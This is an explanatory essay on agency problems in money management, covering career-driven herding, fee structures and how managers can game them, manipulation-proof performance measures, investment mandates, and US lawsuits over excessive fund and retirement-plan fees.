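Ann and Ben decide in turn whether to make the same investment for their clients. It is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each manager is equally likely to be smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Each does research that gives a good or bad signal. A smart manager's signal is right 80 percent of the time, and a dumb manager's is right 50 percent of the time. Two smart managers always get the same signal because they see the same evidence, but dumb managers' mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. Employers later learn whether the investment succeeded and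 revise their opinion of each manager. Ann and Ben care only about their employers' opinion of them.

If Ann were the only manager, she would follow her signal. She doesn't know whether she is smart, so she expects the signal to be right 65 percent of the time. Employers would put her chance of being smart at 62 percent if she turned out to be right and 29 percent if wrong.

Now suppose Ann gets a bad signal and declines to invest. Ben sees this, but his own signal is good. The two signals cancel out, so the odds of success are even. If employers expect Ben to follow his signal, this is how likely they will think he is to be smart:

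| Ben's decision | If the investment succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests alone | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Declines, like Ann | 46% | 65% | 56% |

Suppose Ann has declined an investment and Ben must now decide. If he invests and it fails, he alone is wrong. If he declines and it succeeds, he looks less bad because Ann made the same mistake, and smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Being right alone does little for him, because two smart managers would have agreed. He therefore does better by copying Ann.

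Once employers work out that Ben will copy Ann whatever he finds, they learn nothing from his copying and still think he has a 50 percent chance of being smart. He keeps copying as long as they would take a lone investment as a sign that his signal was good, because investing alone would then lower their estimate to 33 percent on average.

This lowers the returns Ben's clients can expect. An even chance of earning them $12 million or losing them $10 million is worth $1 million on average. Ben would make the investment with his own money if he cared only about profit, but he passes it up when investing theirs. He takes nothing from his clients, but he puts his career ahead of their returns. The way he is evaluated explains why he is tempted to do this, but he gives in out of self-interest.

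In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that Ben might copy Ann even if smart managers did not share the same information. Scharfstein and Stein's argument that herding requires shared information holds only at particular odds, which in this example are even. Suppose instead that the investment starts with a 55 percent chance of success and that signals are independent. Ann gets a good signal and invests. Ben's bad signal cancels hers, which leaves the chance of success at 55 percent. Employers reward him for being right, so he invests too. If success earns $10 million and failure loses $14 million, his clients lose $0.8 million on average.

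Managers don't always gain by herding. As Jiang and Verardo (2018) explain in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, Scharfstein and Stein recognized that rewards for new ideas or for a high ranking could encourage skilled managers to stand apart. Judging managers against their peers can therefore encourage herding or discourage it, depending on whether a manager has more to lose from being wrong alone or more to gain from coming first.

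### Copying people who know more

Another manager's purchase is also evidence that the stock is worth buying. Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published models in 1992 in which investors who care only about profit end up copying each other. Suppose two managers have clearly acted on good signals of their own, each with a 65 percent chance of being right. A third manager with an equally reliable bad signal should still put the chance of success at 65 percent, because his signal cancels only one of the good ones. He should invest, and later managers learn nothing from his decision, so a large crowd may be relying on two people's research.

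A manager who copies for this reason would do the same with her own savings. Her trades look identical to Ben's, so researchers have tried to tell the two motives apart by looking at prices. Prices should move and stay at their new level if herds form because managers have learned something, but they may overshoot and fall back if managers are copying to protect their reputations.

Wermers found that stocks bought by herds of mutual funds outperformed those the herds sold by 4 percent over the next six months, with no sign of a later reversal. He concluded that the results fit herding on information better than herding to protect reputations. In the second half of his sample, though, the difference over the next quarter was significant only for small companies, and studies that follow prices for longer have often found reversals. An average across herds also can't show why any one manager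 joined, since the managers who moved first may have been informed while some of those who followed were protecting themselves.

Jiang and Verardo compared the trades of 2,255 individual active US stock funds from 1990 to 2009 with what institutions as a group had bought and sold in the previous quarter, after allowing for company size, value and past returns. The tenth of funds that followed the crowd most closely did worse, by 2.28 percentage points a year, than the tenth that most often went against it. The gap was the same before and after expenses, so fees don't explain it.

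The contrarian funds also chose better among stocks that other institutions were not trading heavily, and their trades predicted what those institutions would do later. This suggests that the contrarian managers were more skilled. Copying may therefore not explain the 2.28 percent a year that the copiers' clients lost, since an unskilled manager might do even worse by trusting her own judgment.

### Who can afford to stand out

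If managers herd to protect their careers, those with short records should herd most, because employers know least about them. Jiang and Verardo tested this on funds with a single manager. They estimated the chance that a manager would lose her position and disappear from the data by the next quarter, holding past performance and other characteristics constant.

| | Goes against the crowd | Follows the crowd |
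|---|---|---|
| Less experienced managers | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| More experienced managers | 4.4% | 4.0% |

Less experienced managers also herded more. Chevalier and Ellison had reached similar conclusions in a 1999 study of managers' careers that used data from 1992 to 1994. According to Jiang and Verardo, Chevalier and Ellison found that younger managers were more likely to stay close to their peers' investment decisions, and more likely to be fired when they departed from them.

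This is the best evidence that evaluation causes some herding. There is little reason to expect experience to make a manager less greedy, but an established manager clearly has less to fear from a single bad year. The main weakness is that Jiang and Verardo could not always tell a dismissal from a resignation. Contrarian managers tended to be better at their work, so some of those who left may have gone to better jobs.

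*The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) presents a model in which managers with good reputations pay for their own research while those with poor reputations copy others. It also notes that frequent reports of holdings help clients check on a manager but make her portfolio easier to copy.

### Advisers who believe their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) applies the own-money test to a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers mostly invested as their clients did, trading often, chasing past returns, holding too few investments and preferring expensive active funds. Their risk-adjusted returns after fees were about −3 percent a year, similar to their clients'.

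Advisers kept similar portfolios after leaving the industry, when they had nobody left to convince, which suggests they had not bought such funds to make their recommendations more convincing. Most of these advisers seem to have been sincere, which is strong evidence against the idea that bad advice usually comes from people who know better.

The advisers' employers may still have been acting in their own interest. A firm that earns more from expensive funds does not need dishonest advisers if it can hire people who believe in those funds, or train them to. Comparing advisers' personal investments with their recommendations can indicate whether they believe their own advice, but it can't rule out self-interest by the company that hired them and decided what they could sell.

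In *The Tournament Phenomenon Beyond Agency Theory*, Borisov and Lueg (2016) tested whether people who are trailing take more risk even when there is no client money to win. Participants who weren't risk-neutral took more risk after falling behind others, but less after doing badly in absolute terms. Borisov and Lueg think people can't bear to finish below the median.

The experiment shows that this behavior can occur without a financial incentive, so finding it among real managers is weak evidence that they are chasing fees. Real managers may still respond to money, since those with performance bonuses took extra risk when they were close to their benchmark, while those without bonuses did not.

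In many other cases, agents' behavior has closely followed how they were paid. Brokers sold the worse of two nearly identical bonds when it paid them more. Indian insurance agents switched to products whose commissions they did not have to disclose. Hedge funds reported especially high December returns when larger fees were at stake. Mistaken beliefs about investing could explain this only if those beliefs changed with the commission or the month.

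### What happens to work that nobody measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how evaluation can harm clients even when the measure is accurate and the agent means them no harm. Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. An agent has limited time, so rewarding one task also discourages work on the rest.

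Imagine a manager who divides her week between improving this year's return against her benchmark, which her employer can measure, and looking for dangers that may not appear for a decade, which it can't. Each task becomes less productive the longer she spends on it. In thousands of dollars, her clients gain

20 × √(hours on this year's return) + 20 × √(hours on distant dangers).

If she works 40 hours and divides them equally between the two tasks, her clients gain about $179,000. If a bonus for this year's return leads her to spend all 40 hours on that task, they gain only about $126,000. With a flat salary, she might work less but would have no reason to neglect either task. If she divided her time equally, her clients would gain more than under the bonus as long as she worked more than 20 hours.

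Holmström and Milgrom showed that how strongly to reward a measured task should depend on what else the agent has to do. When tasks compete for her time and an important one can't be measured, a weak bonus or none may be best. Their best-known example is paying teachers by test scores, which could draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In money management, the neglected task may be pursuing a good strategy that takes years to work. Lakonishok and colleagues point out that buying cheap, unpopular stocks often pays off slowly and can do very badly at first, while clients may dismiss a manager after a few poor quarters. A manager who would wait five years with her own money can't risk waiting that long with theirs. Herding fits the same logic, since clients can check whether she looks reasonable next to her peers more easily than whether she thinks independently.

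### Which failures each diagnosis explains

Evaluation can't explain the secret trading deals that fund companies made with Canary, or KKR's charges for failed purchases. No client would have judged these firms worse for behaving honestly. In such cases, somebody chose to benefit the firm at clients' expense and relied on clients not finding out.

The way managers are evaluated explains herding among inexperienced managers, and the caution of trailing managers who fear dismissal, better than self-interest does. It also fits the behavior of pension staff who replace managers after bad years without improving returns, and of consultants who recommend products that stay close to their benchmarks. These people gain job security, but little that a client could demand back. Much of the expensive advice in Linnainmaa and colleagues' study was honestly mistaken, and higher ethical standards or longer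 evaluation periods would do little to change the advisers' beliefs.

Explaining closet indexing requires both self-interest and the way managers are evaluated. Fear of falling behind the benchmark can explain why a manager holds most of the stocks in it, but not why her company still charges savers a fee for active management or, like Henderson, tells only its institutional clients that it has become less active.

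Window dressing and quarter-end price inflation also depend on both self-interest and evaluation. Managers act when they do because clients look at holdings and returns on known dates. But a manager who does either knows that the result will mislead people. Judging her over a longer period would make each trick less valuable, and punishing her when she is caught would make it riskier.

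## What pay contracts can and cannot fix

A client who can't watch a manager work can still try to pay her in a way that rewards good work, but the manager may find some other way to earn the money.

### Fees that fall as well as rise

A fulcrum fee makes the manager's company share in bad results as well as good ones. It rises when the fund beats its benchmark and falls by as much when the fund trails:

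fee = base fee + rate × (fund return − benchmark return), within an upper and a lower limit.

Elton, Gruber and Blake (2002), in *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds*, give an example with a base fee of 1 percent, a rate of 0.10 and limits at 4 percentage points either side of the benchmark. On a $100 million fund, the company earns $1 million for matching the benchmark, $1.4 million for beating it by 4 points or more, and $600,000 for trailing by 4 points or more.

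In 1940, Congress barred investment advisers from taking a share of their clients' gains, but the ban did not cover mutual funds. According to the SEC's *Performance Based Advisory Compensation* (1992), 48 of 137 funds that later paid performance fees gave a bonus for good results with no penalty for bad ones, and another 45 offered rewards much larger than the penalties. Congress extended the ban to mutual funds in 1970. The U.S. Code's *Investment advisory contracts* still exempts only fees that rise and fall in proportion to performance against an index.

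Hedge funds can charge one-sided fees because the law makes exceptions for wealthy clients and many private funds. In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi calculate that over 22 years investors paid about 50 percent of their combined profits in incentive fees, instead of the contractual 20 percent. The share was higher partly because managers who later lost money did not return the fees they had earned on earlier gains.

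A fulcrum fee reduces the reward for gambling, but its lower limit restores some of it. In the example, once a manager is 8 points behind, falling further doesn't reduce her company's fee, but a big enough win would raise it. Grinblatt and Titman's *Adverse Risk Incentives and the Design of Performance-Based Contracts* shows that for some common strategies, a contract avoids bad risk incentives if its penalties outweigh its rewards, which is more than the US rule requires. The rule also doesn't cover the one-sided bonuses that companies give their stock-pickers.

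Elton and colleagues compared the performance of funds with fulcrum fees and similar funds without them from 1990 to 1999. Only 108 of 6,716 US stock and bond funds used these fees in 1999, but they held 10.5 percent of the assets. Their risk-adjusted returns were 0.084 percentage points a month higher than those of the similar funds, or about 1 point a year. Slightly more than half of the advantage came from choosing better investments and the rest from lower expenses.

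The funds also took more risk when they were losing. Among stock funds that calculated the fee over three years, those in the bottom fifth after two years raised the variance of their returns around the benchmark by 58 percent in the third year, compared with 24 percent for those in the top fifth. The gap was just over a third as large among funds without fulcrum fees. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, but it was in the direction we would expect from the lower limit.

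The fee probably did not cause the better returns. After an adjustment for expenses, funds run by the company's own managers did better than similar funds, but those run by outside managers, who had less say over their terms, did not. Good companies may therefore choose fulcrum fees to advertise their skill. This seems to work, since funds with these fees grew about 10 percentage points a year faster than comparable funds.

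Companies could also escape the penalty. All 18 funds that dropped fulcrum fees during the decade had been losing money on them. Nine of the 18 soon merged or closed, and the other nine raised their expense ratios by an average of 0.16 percentage points.

### Why a larger bonus may not buy more research

Suppose a manager's research leads her to expect a stock to beat the market by 5 percent. She receives a fixed share of the fund's gains and losses, and she is willing to put $500,000 of her own pay at risk on the stock. She buys $50 million of it if her share is 1 percent, but only $25 million if her share is 2 percent.

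| Her share | Position in the stock | Her expected gain | Clients' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $25,000 | $2,475,000 |
| 2% | $25 million | $25,000 | $1,225,000 |

Neal Stoughton's *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem* (1993) found that managers paid in proportion to returns do far too little research. Doubling a manager's share of returns gives her no more reason to do research, and it halves what clients gain from her research.

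Paying a manager for her return above a benchmark doesn't increase her reward for research. If her pay depends on how far she beats the S&P 500, she can protect herself by holding the index and adding her own ideas on top. The fund then moves toward the index whether or not the index suits the client. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer therefore argued in *Does It All Add Up?* (1997) that benchmark-linked pay generally leads to the wrong portfolio for the client without encouraging effort.

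Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021), in *Carrot and Stick*, are more optimistic. In their model, a symmetric fee tied to the appropriate benchmark can move the fund's risk toward what clients want and give clients nearly all the value of the manager's information. But finding that benchmark is hard, given that many US funds have named one that didn't match their style.

Limits on what the manager can trade also change the result. Suppose the contract in the example caps any one position at $20 million. She then buys $20 million of the stock under either contract, and expects to earn $10,000 with a 1 percent share or $20,000 with a 2 percent share, so the larger share now gives her a reason to do more research. *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, by Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, concludes that trading restrictions are essential because without them a manager can undo the incentives in her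 contract.

### Managers' own money

Clients often like a manager to invest in her own fund. According to the SEC's staff report, the agency let some advisers charge wealthy clients performance fees in the 1970s, generally where the advisers had invested substantial money alongside those clients and so had less reason to take undue risks. But a manager with most of her savings in a fund may run it too cautiously for clients who have only a small part of their savings in it.

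Ajay Khorana, Henri Servaes and Lei Wedge found in *Portfolio Manager Ownership and Fund Performance* (2007) that about half of the US managers they studied had money in their own funds. A fund's later risk-adjusted return was about 0.03 percentage points higher for each 0.01 percent of the fund that its managers owned.

The better performance is more likely to come from managers investing in funds they expect to do well than from such small stakes making them work harder. A manager with $1 million in a $1 billion fund owns 0.1 percent of it. For that stake, the estimate implies an extra return of about 0.3 percentage points, or $3 million a year, of which her share is $3,000. Khorana and colleagues also found larger stakes in funds that had already done well. Ownership may still be a useful sign for clients, but it would be less informative if a company ordered every manager to invest, because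 managers with doubts about their funds would have to invest too.

### What portfolio managers are paid for

*Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, a 2016 draft by Ma, Tang and Gómez, reported that funds whose managers had performance bonuses later did better, especially when the company measured performance over a longer period. But the version published in 2019 found little evidence that any particular pay arrangement predicted better results.

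*Are Mutual Fund Managers Paid for Investment Skill?* (2018), by Markus Ibert and colleagues, used official income records to study the pay of fund managers in Sweden. It found that pay rose with the fees a manager's funds brought in, though less than proportionally, and responded surprisingly little to performance. A manager paid this way has more reason to keep a fund large than to beat its benchmark.

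European and offshore mutual funds may charge one-sided performance fees. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino found that from 2001 to 2010, funds with stronger short-term incentives from benchmark-linked fees made larger bets away from their benchmarks. This effect almost disappeared among funds with the most future income at stake, which suggests that a long horizon restrains risk-taking. The funds that made larger bets did not clearly earn better returns, so there is little sign that the fees led to better management for clients.

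A contract also controls only part of what a manager stands to gain, because a client who changes the incentive fee leaves in place the future fees the manager earns when good performance attracts new money. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2016), in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, estimated that the average hedge fund manager gains at least 39 cents when investors gain a dollar, and that these future fees are worth at least 1.4 times as much to her as her incentive fee and her own stake in the fund combined.

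### How to fake a good record

Paying for performance may attract skilled managers without driving away the rest. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) showed that a manager with no skill can copy a skilled manager's returns without knowing how he earns them.

Suppose the skilled manager beats cash by 10 percent every year. An imitator with a $100 million fund sells options that will pay their buyers a total of $110 million if the stock market falls below a certain level. The buyers pay her $10 million, which is a fair price if the chance of a payout is 1 in 11. The fund now holds $110 million, enough to pay the buyers in full. If the market stays above that level, the fund keeps the $10 million and she reports a 10 percent gain. If the market falls below it, the full $110 million goes to the buyers and her clients lose everything.

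The fund survives each year with probability 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, and five years with probability

(1/1.1)⁵ ≈ 62 percent.

If 1,000 managers did this independently, about 621 would have perfect five-year records. Statistical tests would reveal no flaw in those records, because the returns are as good and steady as the skilled manager's. Some of the imitators may be honest, but Foster and Young point out that clients fare just as badly with a manager who sincerely believes she has outsmarted the market.

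Such an imitator could expect to collect more than $40 million over ten years from a $100 million fund that charges 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits. A high-water mark wouldn't reduce these fees, because the fund has no losses to recover before it collapses.

Delaying the performance fee helps only a little. If the imitator had to wait ten years for it, she would have a 38.6 percent chance of collecting about $43 million, so the fee would be worth nearly $17 million to her on average. (The working paper calls the $43 million the expected payment, but that is the amount she gets if the fund survives.)

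### Why penalties may not help

A client could require the manager to put up a deposit that she would forfeit if the fund collapses. Suppose the deposit is $10 million, held in cash for five years. The skilled manager could have invested that money herself and ended up with $16.1 million, measured relative to cash, so she will sign the contract only if it pays her at least $6.1 million.

At that fee, the imitator has a 62.1 percent chance of earning $6.1 million and a 37.9 percent chance of losing $10 million. Her expected gain and expected loss are both about $3.8 million, so she breaks even. A fee high enough to attract the skilled manager also attracts the imitator, so the client cannot deter the imitator by lowering the fee without losing the skilled manager too.

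The same thing happens with any deposit D, fee F and record. Let R be how much a dollar grows relative to cash over the whole contract (1.61 here).

Skilled manager signs if F ≥ D × (R − 1).

Imitator signs if F / R ≥ D × (1 − 1/R), which is the same as F ≥ D × (R − 1).

This proof assumes that the skilled manager could earn her usual return on the deposit elsewhere. If her strategy has no room for more money, tying up the deposit costs her less, and a penalty could deter the imitator without deterring her. The proof also assumes that the imitator cares only about average earnings, but most people would hesitate to take a 38 percent chance of losing $10 million. Foster and Young reply that the imitator could spread the risk by secretly running several funds with independent bets, but few people could raise the money for that. In practice, penalties probably keep out some imitators, though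 they can't guarantee that the managers who remain are skilled.

Requiring the manager to invest in the fund has a similar weakness. The options are fairly priced, so they don't change the average value of her stake, and she may be able to offset her losses with trades outside the fund.

### Disclosure and limits on losses

The imitator's scheme works only if clients can't see the options. In the published version of their paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, Foster and Young conclude that delaying a manager's bonus or clawing back her past pay will not stop this gaming unless clients can also see her positions and strategies. Clients then have to understand those positions and strategies, and rivals can copy them.

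A limit on borrowing would not stop the imitator, because she borrows nothing. A limit on the fund's losses would be more useful. If the fund can't lose more than 20 percent in a year, a fair bet that gains 10 percent can win at most two times in three on average, so a false record becomes much harder to keep up.

| Years | Chance of a perfect record if the fund can lose everything | If it can lose at most 20% a year |
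|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | 62% | 13% |
| 10 | 39% | 2% |

The limit also protects clients when the bet fails. But someone independent has to check the fund's positions, because until the first loss, an imitator's returns look the same whether or not she respects the limit.

### Performance measures that resist manipulation

Managers can also game the measures clients use to compare funds. A manager who has been lucky for six months can raise her expected Sharpe ratio for the year by taking less risk in the second half, with no skill at all. William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch designed a measure to prevent this in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007). For yearly returns and a fairly cautious client, it is

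score = −½ × ln(average of 1/x²),

where x is what a dollar in the fund grew to that year, divided by what a dollar in cash grew to. The score is the steady yearly return above cash that the client would find just as attractive. Large losses lower it sharply, because 1/x² becomes enormous as x approaches zero.

A fund that beats cash by 5 percent every year for ten years has the same average return over cash as one that beats it by 10 percent for nine years and then trails it by 40 percent in the tenth. The first scores 4.9 percent and the second −1.1 percent.

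A manager with no special information can't raise her expected score by selling options or changing her risk partway through. Foster and Young contrast this with the finding that she can game any performance fee. Both results hold because a score can fall without limit after a collapse, while a manager can't pay back more than she has.

The measure still can't reflect a loss that hasn't happened. After nine years, the second fund's score was 9.5 percent, almost twice the first fund's. The measure also can't correct for smoothed returns.

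### When a narrower mandate works better than a bonus

A client can also forbid the trades that make a bonus easy to earn. Suppose trustees hire a manager to research small Japanese companies and offer her a bonus for beating an index of them. The research takes effort she values at $100,000 and raises her chance of winning the bonus from 40 to 60 percent. A bonus of $500,000 is just enough to make the research worthwhile for her, because the extra 20 percentage points are worth $100,000.

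Suppose her mandate also lets her sell options against a market crash, which would win her the bonus 90 percent of the time with no research. No bonus is large enough to make her do the research, because each dollar the trustees add to the bonus is worth, on average, 60 cents to her if she does the research and 90 cents if she sells options. Banning the options restores her reason to do the research without raising her pay.

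In Zhiguo He and Wei Xiong's model in *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (2013), giving a manager freedom to invest more widely weakens the link between her effort in her own market and the fund's results, so it costs more to motivate her. The problem is worse when she can buy investments that usually pay a little and occasionally lose a lot. They conclude that most managers should have narrow mandates, and that only exceptionally talented ones can use the extra freedom well enough to justify the cost.

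A narrow mandate keeps clients out of good investments outside it. If it holds the manager very close to her benchmark, she may become a closet indexer on the client's own instructions, and her fee should be lower to match. But trustees can check whether she follows her mandate far more easily than they can judge her skill. The bank that holds the fund's assets can report within a day that she has sold options, whereas her returns might show no sign of trouble for ten years.

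## Excessive-fee lawsuits

Savers who can't negotiate their fees can sometimes ask a court to review them. In the United States, shareholders of a mutual fund can sue the company that manages it under section 36(b) of the Investment Company Act. Private-sector employees can sue the people who run their employer's retirement plan under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). No fund shareholder has ever won an award in court, but employees' suits over fees and poor investments led to about $1.27 billion in settlements from 2020 to 2025.

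### Suing the fund company

A fund's board must approve the fund company's contract every year, but boards almost never hire a different company. In 1970, Congress concluded that ordinary bargaining did not set fund fees, so it gave fund companies a fiduciary duty over the fees they receive and let shareholders sue them for breaching it. Shareholders must prove the breach and can recover only actual losses, going back no more than a year before the suit. Any money recovered goes to the fund. Curtis and Morley (2015), in *The Flawed Mechanics of Mutual Fund Fee Litigation*, point out that some of it ends up with investors who never paid the fees, and that the law adds no penalty to deter overcharging.

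Brown (2024), in *Gartenberg, Jones, BlackRock and the Demise of § 36(b) Litigation*, traces how judges made these cases hard to win. In Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch (1982), a federal appeals court ruled that a fee breaks the law only if it is wildly out of proportion to the work the company does and higher than independent parties could have agreed on by bargaining. Judges weigh six factors, which PLANSPONSOR lists:

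- the nature and quality of the services
- how profitable the fund is for the company
- "fall-out" benefits, meaning other business the company gains from running the fund
- economies of scale, and whether shareholders get a share of them
- the fees of similar funds
- how independent and conscientious the fund's outside directors are

None of these factors specifies how high a fee must be to be illegal. In a 1987 case, the fund company won even though the judge was willing to assume that its profit margin had reached 77 percent.

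Investors in the Oakmark funds later sued Harris Associates, which charged them more than it charged its pension clients. An appeals court ruled that the law required fund companies to be honest about their fees but left the amount to the market. According to Gibson Dunn, Judge Richard Posner objected that his colleagues relied too much on competition.

In *Jones v. Harris Associates L.P.* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court brought back the Gartenberg test. Judges could compare a mutual fund's fee with what other kinds of clients paid, but had to be wary of poor comparisons, since a mutual fund has shareholders who come and go every day and a pension account does not. Ropes & Gray (2010) explained that a gap in fees could get a case to trial only if it was large, different services could not explain it, and investors had other evidence that the fee was out of line. The Court also told judges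 to defer to a well-informed board that had reviewed the fee carefully, even if they would have chosen a lower one, but to look harder if the board's review was poor or the fund's manager had withheld important information. The appeals court ruled for Harris again in 2015 (*Jerry Jones v. Harris Associates*).

Shareholders then turned to a closer comparison, the fees that many fund companies charge to manage other companies' funds. These fees are often lower, and shareholders argued that they were the fair price for the same work. Goodwin (2018) reports that investors had filed more than 20 fee suits between the Jones decision and March 2018, and that a court had just rejected this argument without a trial. BlackRock later won at trial against a similar claim for more than $1.5 billion, according to Cornerstone Research, which supported the defense's expert. Brown found no section 36(b) suits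 pending against fund companies by mid-2023.

The suits may not have targeted the funds with the most excessive fees. Curtis and Morley (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Mutual Fund Excessive Fee Litigation*, examined nearly all the complaints filed from 2000 to 2009. High fees somewhat predicted which funds investors would sue, but the size of the fund family was a better predictor. *The Past and Present of Mutual Fund Fee Litigation under Section 36(b)* adds that settlements were common and that there was little evidence the suits lowered fees at the funds involved.

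### Should a fund pay what a pension plan pays?

John Freeman and Stewart Brown argued in 2001 that mutual funds paid far more than pension plans for much the same portfolio management. Eliot Spitzer, quoted in an article by Johnsen, claimed that fund investors would save more than $10 billion a year if they paid institutional rates.

Brown's newer paper gives a typical example of how funds pay. BlackRock's Equity Dividend fund had average assets of $19.2 billion in the year to April 2023 and paid 0.56 percent, or about $108 million, for portfolio management. It paid for administration and distribution separately, so record-keeping and marketing costs can't easily explain why the management fee should be higher than a pension plan's. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would have saved shareholders $19 million a year in total, but only $10 for someone with $10,000 in the fund.

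In *Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2007), which the Investment Company Institute commissioned, John Coates and Glenn Hubbard replied that investors don't need a tough board, because they can "fire" a fund company by selling their shares. New funds open all the time, and Coates and Hubbard estimated that higher management fees significantly reduced a fund's market share. They argued that a company has to keep fees low to retain its price-sensitive clients, which also benefits everyone else in the fund.

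Brown answers that a company with high profit margins may do better by letting price-sensitive clients leave than by cutting fees for everyone. From 1996 to 2021, the average cost of index mutual funds fell by about two-thirds, while management fees at active funds fell only from 0.488 to 0.453 percent of assets. Over the same period, active funds' assets grew from $1.2 trillion to $13.9 trillion, which should have made each dollar cheaper to manage.

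Brown is hardly neutral, since he is defending his own earlier work and accuses Coates and Hubbard of "duplicity". His averages also don't show how much any one fund overcharged, because the industry's assets can grow when the number of funds increases as well as when each fund gets larger. But his explanation is consistent with other evidence that funds sold through brokers raised their fees when Vanguard's index funds entered a market. Even if expensive funds lose clients, as Coates and Hubbard argue, that may not protect the clients who stay.

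### Suing the people who run a retirement plan

Employees who sue over fees under ERISA sue the plan's fiduciaries, usually a committee of the employer's executives, for choosing or keeping a bad deal. They don't have to show that a fund company charged too much. Fiduciaries must act loyally and prudently, and can be personally liable for losses if they don't. These suits began to multiply on September 11, 2006, when the St. Louis lawyer Jerome Schlichter sued several large companies, according to InvestmentNews' *Jerry Schlichter's fee lawsuits have left an indelible mark* (2017).

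The BlackRock fund shows why a committee's choices matter. One share class, sold only to certain employers' plans, cost 1.27 percent a year, and another cost 0.58 percent for the same portfolio. A plan with $10 million invested would pay $69,000 more a year in the first class than in the second. Part of the difference may pay for record-keeping that the plan would otherwise buy elsewhere, but a careful committee should know what the extra money buys. A judge doesn't need to decide what a fund should cost to ask whether the committee checked.

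Employees of Edison International sued over this kind of choice in Tibble v. Edison (2015). The lower courts had ruled that the employees were too late to challenge funds added to the plan more than six years earlier. The Supreme Court disagreed, because fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor a plan's investments and remove imprudent ones. Employees can therefore sue over a failure to monitor within the last six years, even if the plan added the fund before then.

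An appeals court dismissed the suit in Hughes v. Northwestern partly because the plan also offered the kind of low-cost funds the employees wanted. In 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that offering good funds doesn't excuse offering bad ones. It also told judges to allow for the range of reasonable decisions a fiduciary might make, which employers could cite in their defense. The appeals court later let excessive-fee claims in the case go ahead, according to Mondaq.

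Judges have been inconsistent about how much detail a complaint needs. Chirinos, Rachal and colleagues (2022), in *ERISA Fee and Investment Litigation*, counted 17 cases in which judges dismissed every claim, 17 in which they dismissed none, and 22 with mixed results. They also noted that judges had ruled differently on very similar claims.

Cunningham v. Cornell (2025) made some claims much easier to start. ERISA generally bans deals between a plan and the firms that serve it, but exempts deals for necessary services at a reasonable price. Without the exemption, no plan could pay a record-keeper. The Supreme Court ruled that employees need only allege a deal of the banned kind, and that the employer must raise and prove the exemption (Goodwin, 2025). Justice Samuel Alito agreed but warned of "untoward practical results", since employees could now sue over ordinary, innocent contracts. According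 to Bloomberg Law's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit*, he suggested that judges make employees answer an employer's claim of exemption early in the case.

### The Intel case and the Labor Department

After the 2008 crisis, Intel's retirement plan put some of its employees' savings into hedge funds and private equity to limit losses. Winston Anderson, a former employee, sued in 2019 because these investments had trailed ordinary stocks and bonds. The lower courts dismissed his case because he had not identified a "meaningful benchmark", a comparable investment that had done better. Mondaq's *Modernization Of DC Plan Investments* reports that the appeals court also stressed that Intel had told employees its funds would probably lag a little in strong markets.

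The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to decide whether such complaints need a meaningful benchmark (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards*, 2026). It heard the case on October 6 and has not yet ruled. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Signals Support for ‘Meaningful Benchmark’ Requirement in ERISA Plan Underperformance* reports that the justices seemed inclined to require a benchmark, and that Anderson's lawyer conceded that some comparison is necessary. The government suggested that the comparison fund should only have to share the disputed fund's goals.

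Some rule like this makes sense because a fund designed to lose less in a crash will usually trail the S&P 500 in a boom. But a strict version would give the most protection to the most unusual funds. If an employer builds its own mix of hedge funds and private equity, there may be no similar fund to compare it with, and employees can't see the committee's records until a judge lets the case proceed.

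The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has sided with Intel. In 2026 it also proposed a rule, which is not yet final, on how fiduciaries should choose investments, including private ones. The proposal includes a meaningful benchmark as one criterion, according to The Daily Upside's *Supreme Court May Decide the Future of 401(k) Investment Benchmarks*. One of the department's senior lawyers says it wants to end "regulation by opportunistic litigation." In December 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on abusive suits, but Bove, in *22% of ERISA Lawsuits in 2025 Involved Health Plans*, thought Congress was unlikely to change the law.

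### Whether the suits lowered fees

Employees filed 155 ERISA class actions in 2025, 98 of them against retirement plans like 401(k)s, according to 401(k) Specialist's *155 ERISA Fiduciary Lawsuits Filed in 2025 as Litigation Broadens* (2026). They filed nearly 70 more in the first quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 40 a year earlier, but Bloomberg Law's *ERISA Class Actions Soar in 2026 as New Legal Theories Emerge* (2026) found that only one was mainly about fees. Many of the newer suits concern weak investment returns or extra health-insurance charges for smokers.

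Bove works for Encore Fiduciary, which insures employers against these suits. His yearly figures for fee and investment cases from 2020 to 2025 add up to 192 settlements averaging about $6.6 million. Lawyers typically take a third of a settlement. The law firm Davis & Harman, which defends employers, examined 27 settlements from 2025. The median payment was $67.79 per person, while the employees' lawyers collected an average of $1.59 million per case, according to PLANADVISER's *ERISA Settlements Provided $68 per Plaintiff in 2025*.

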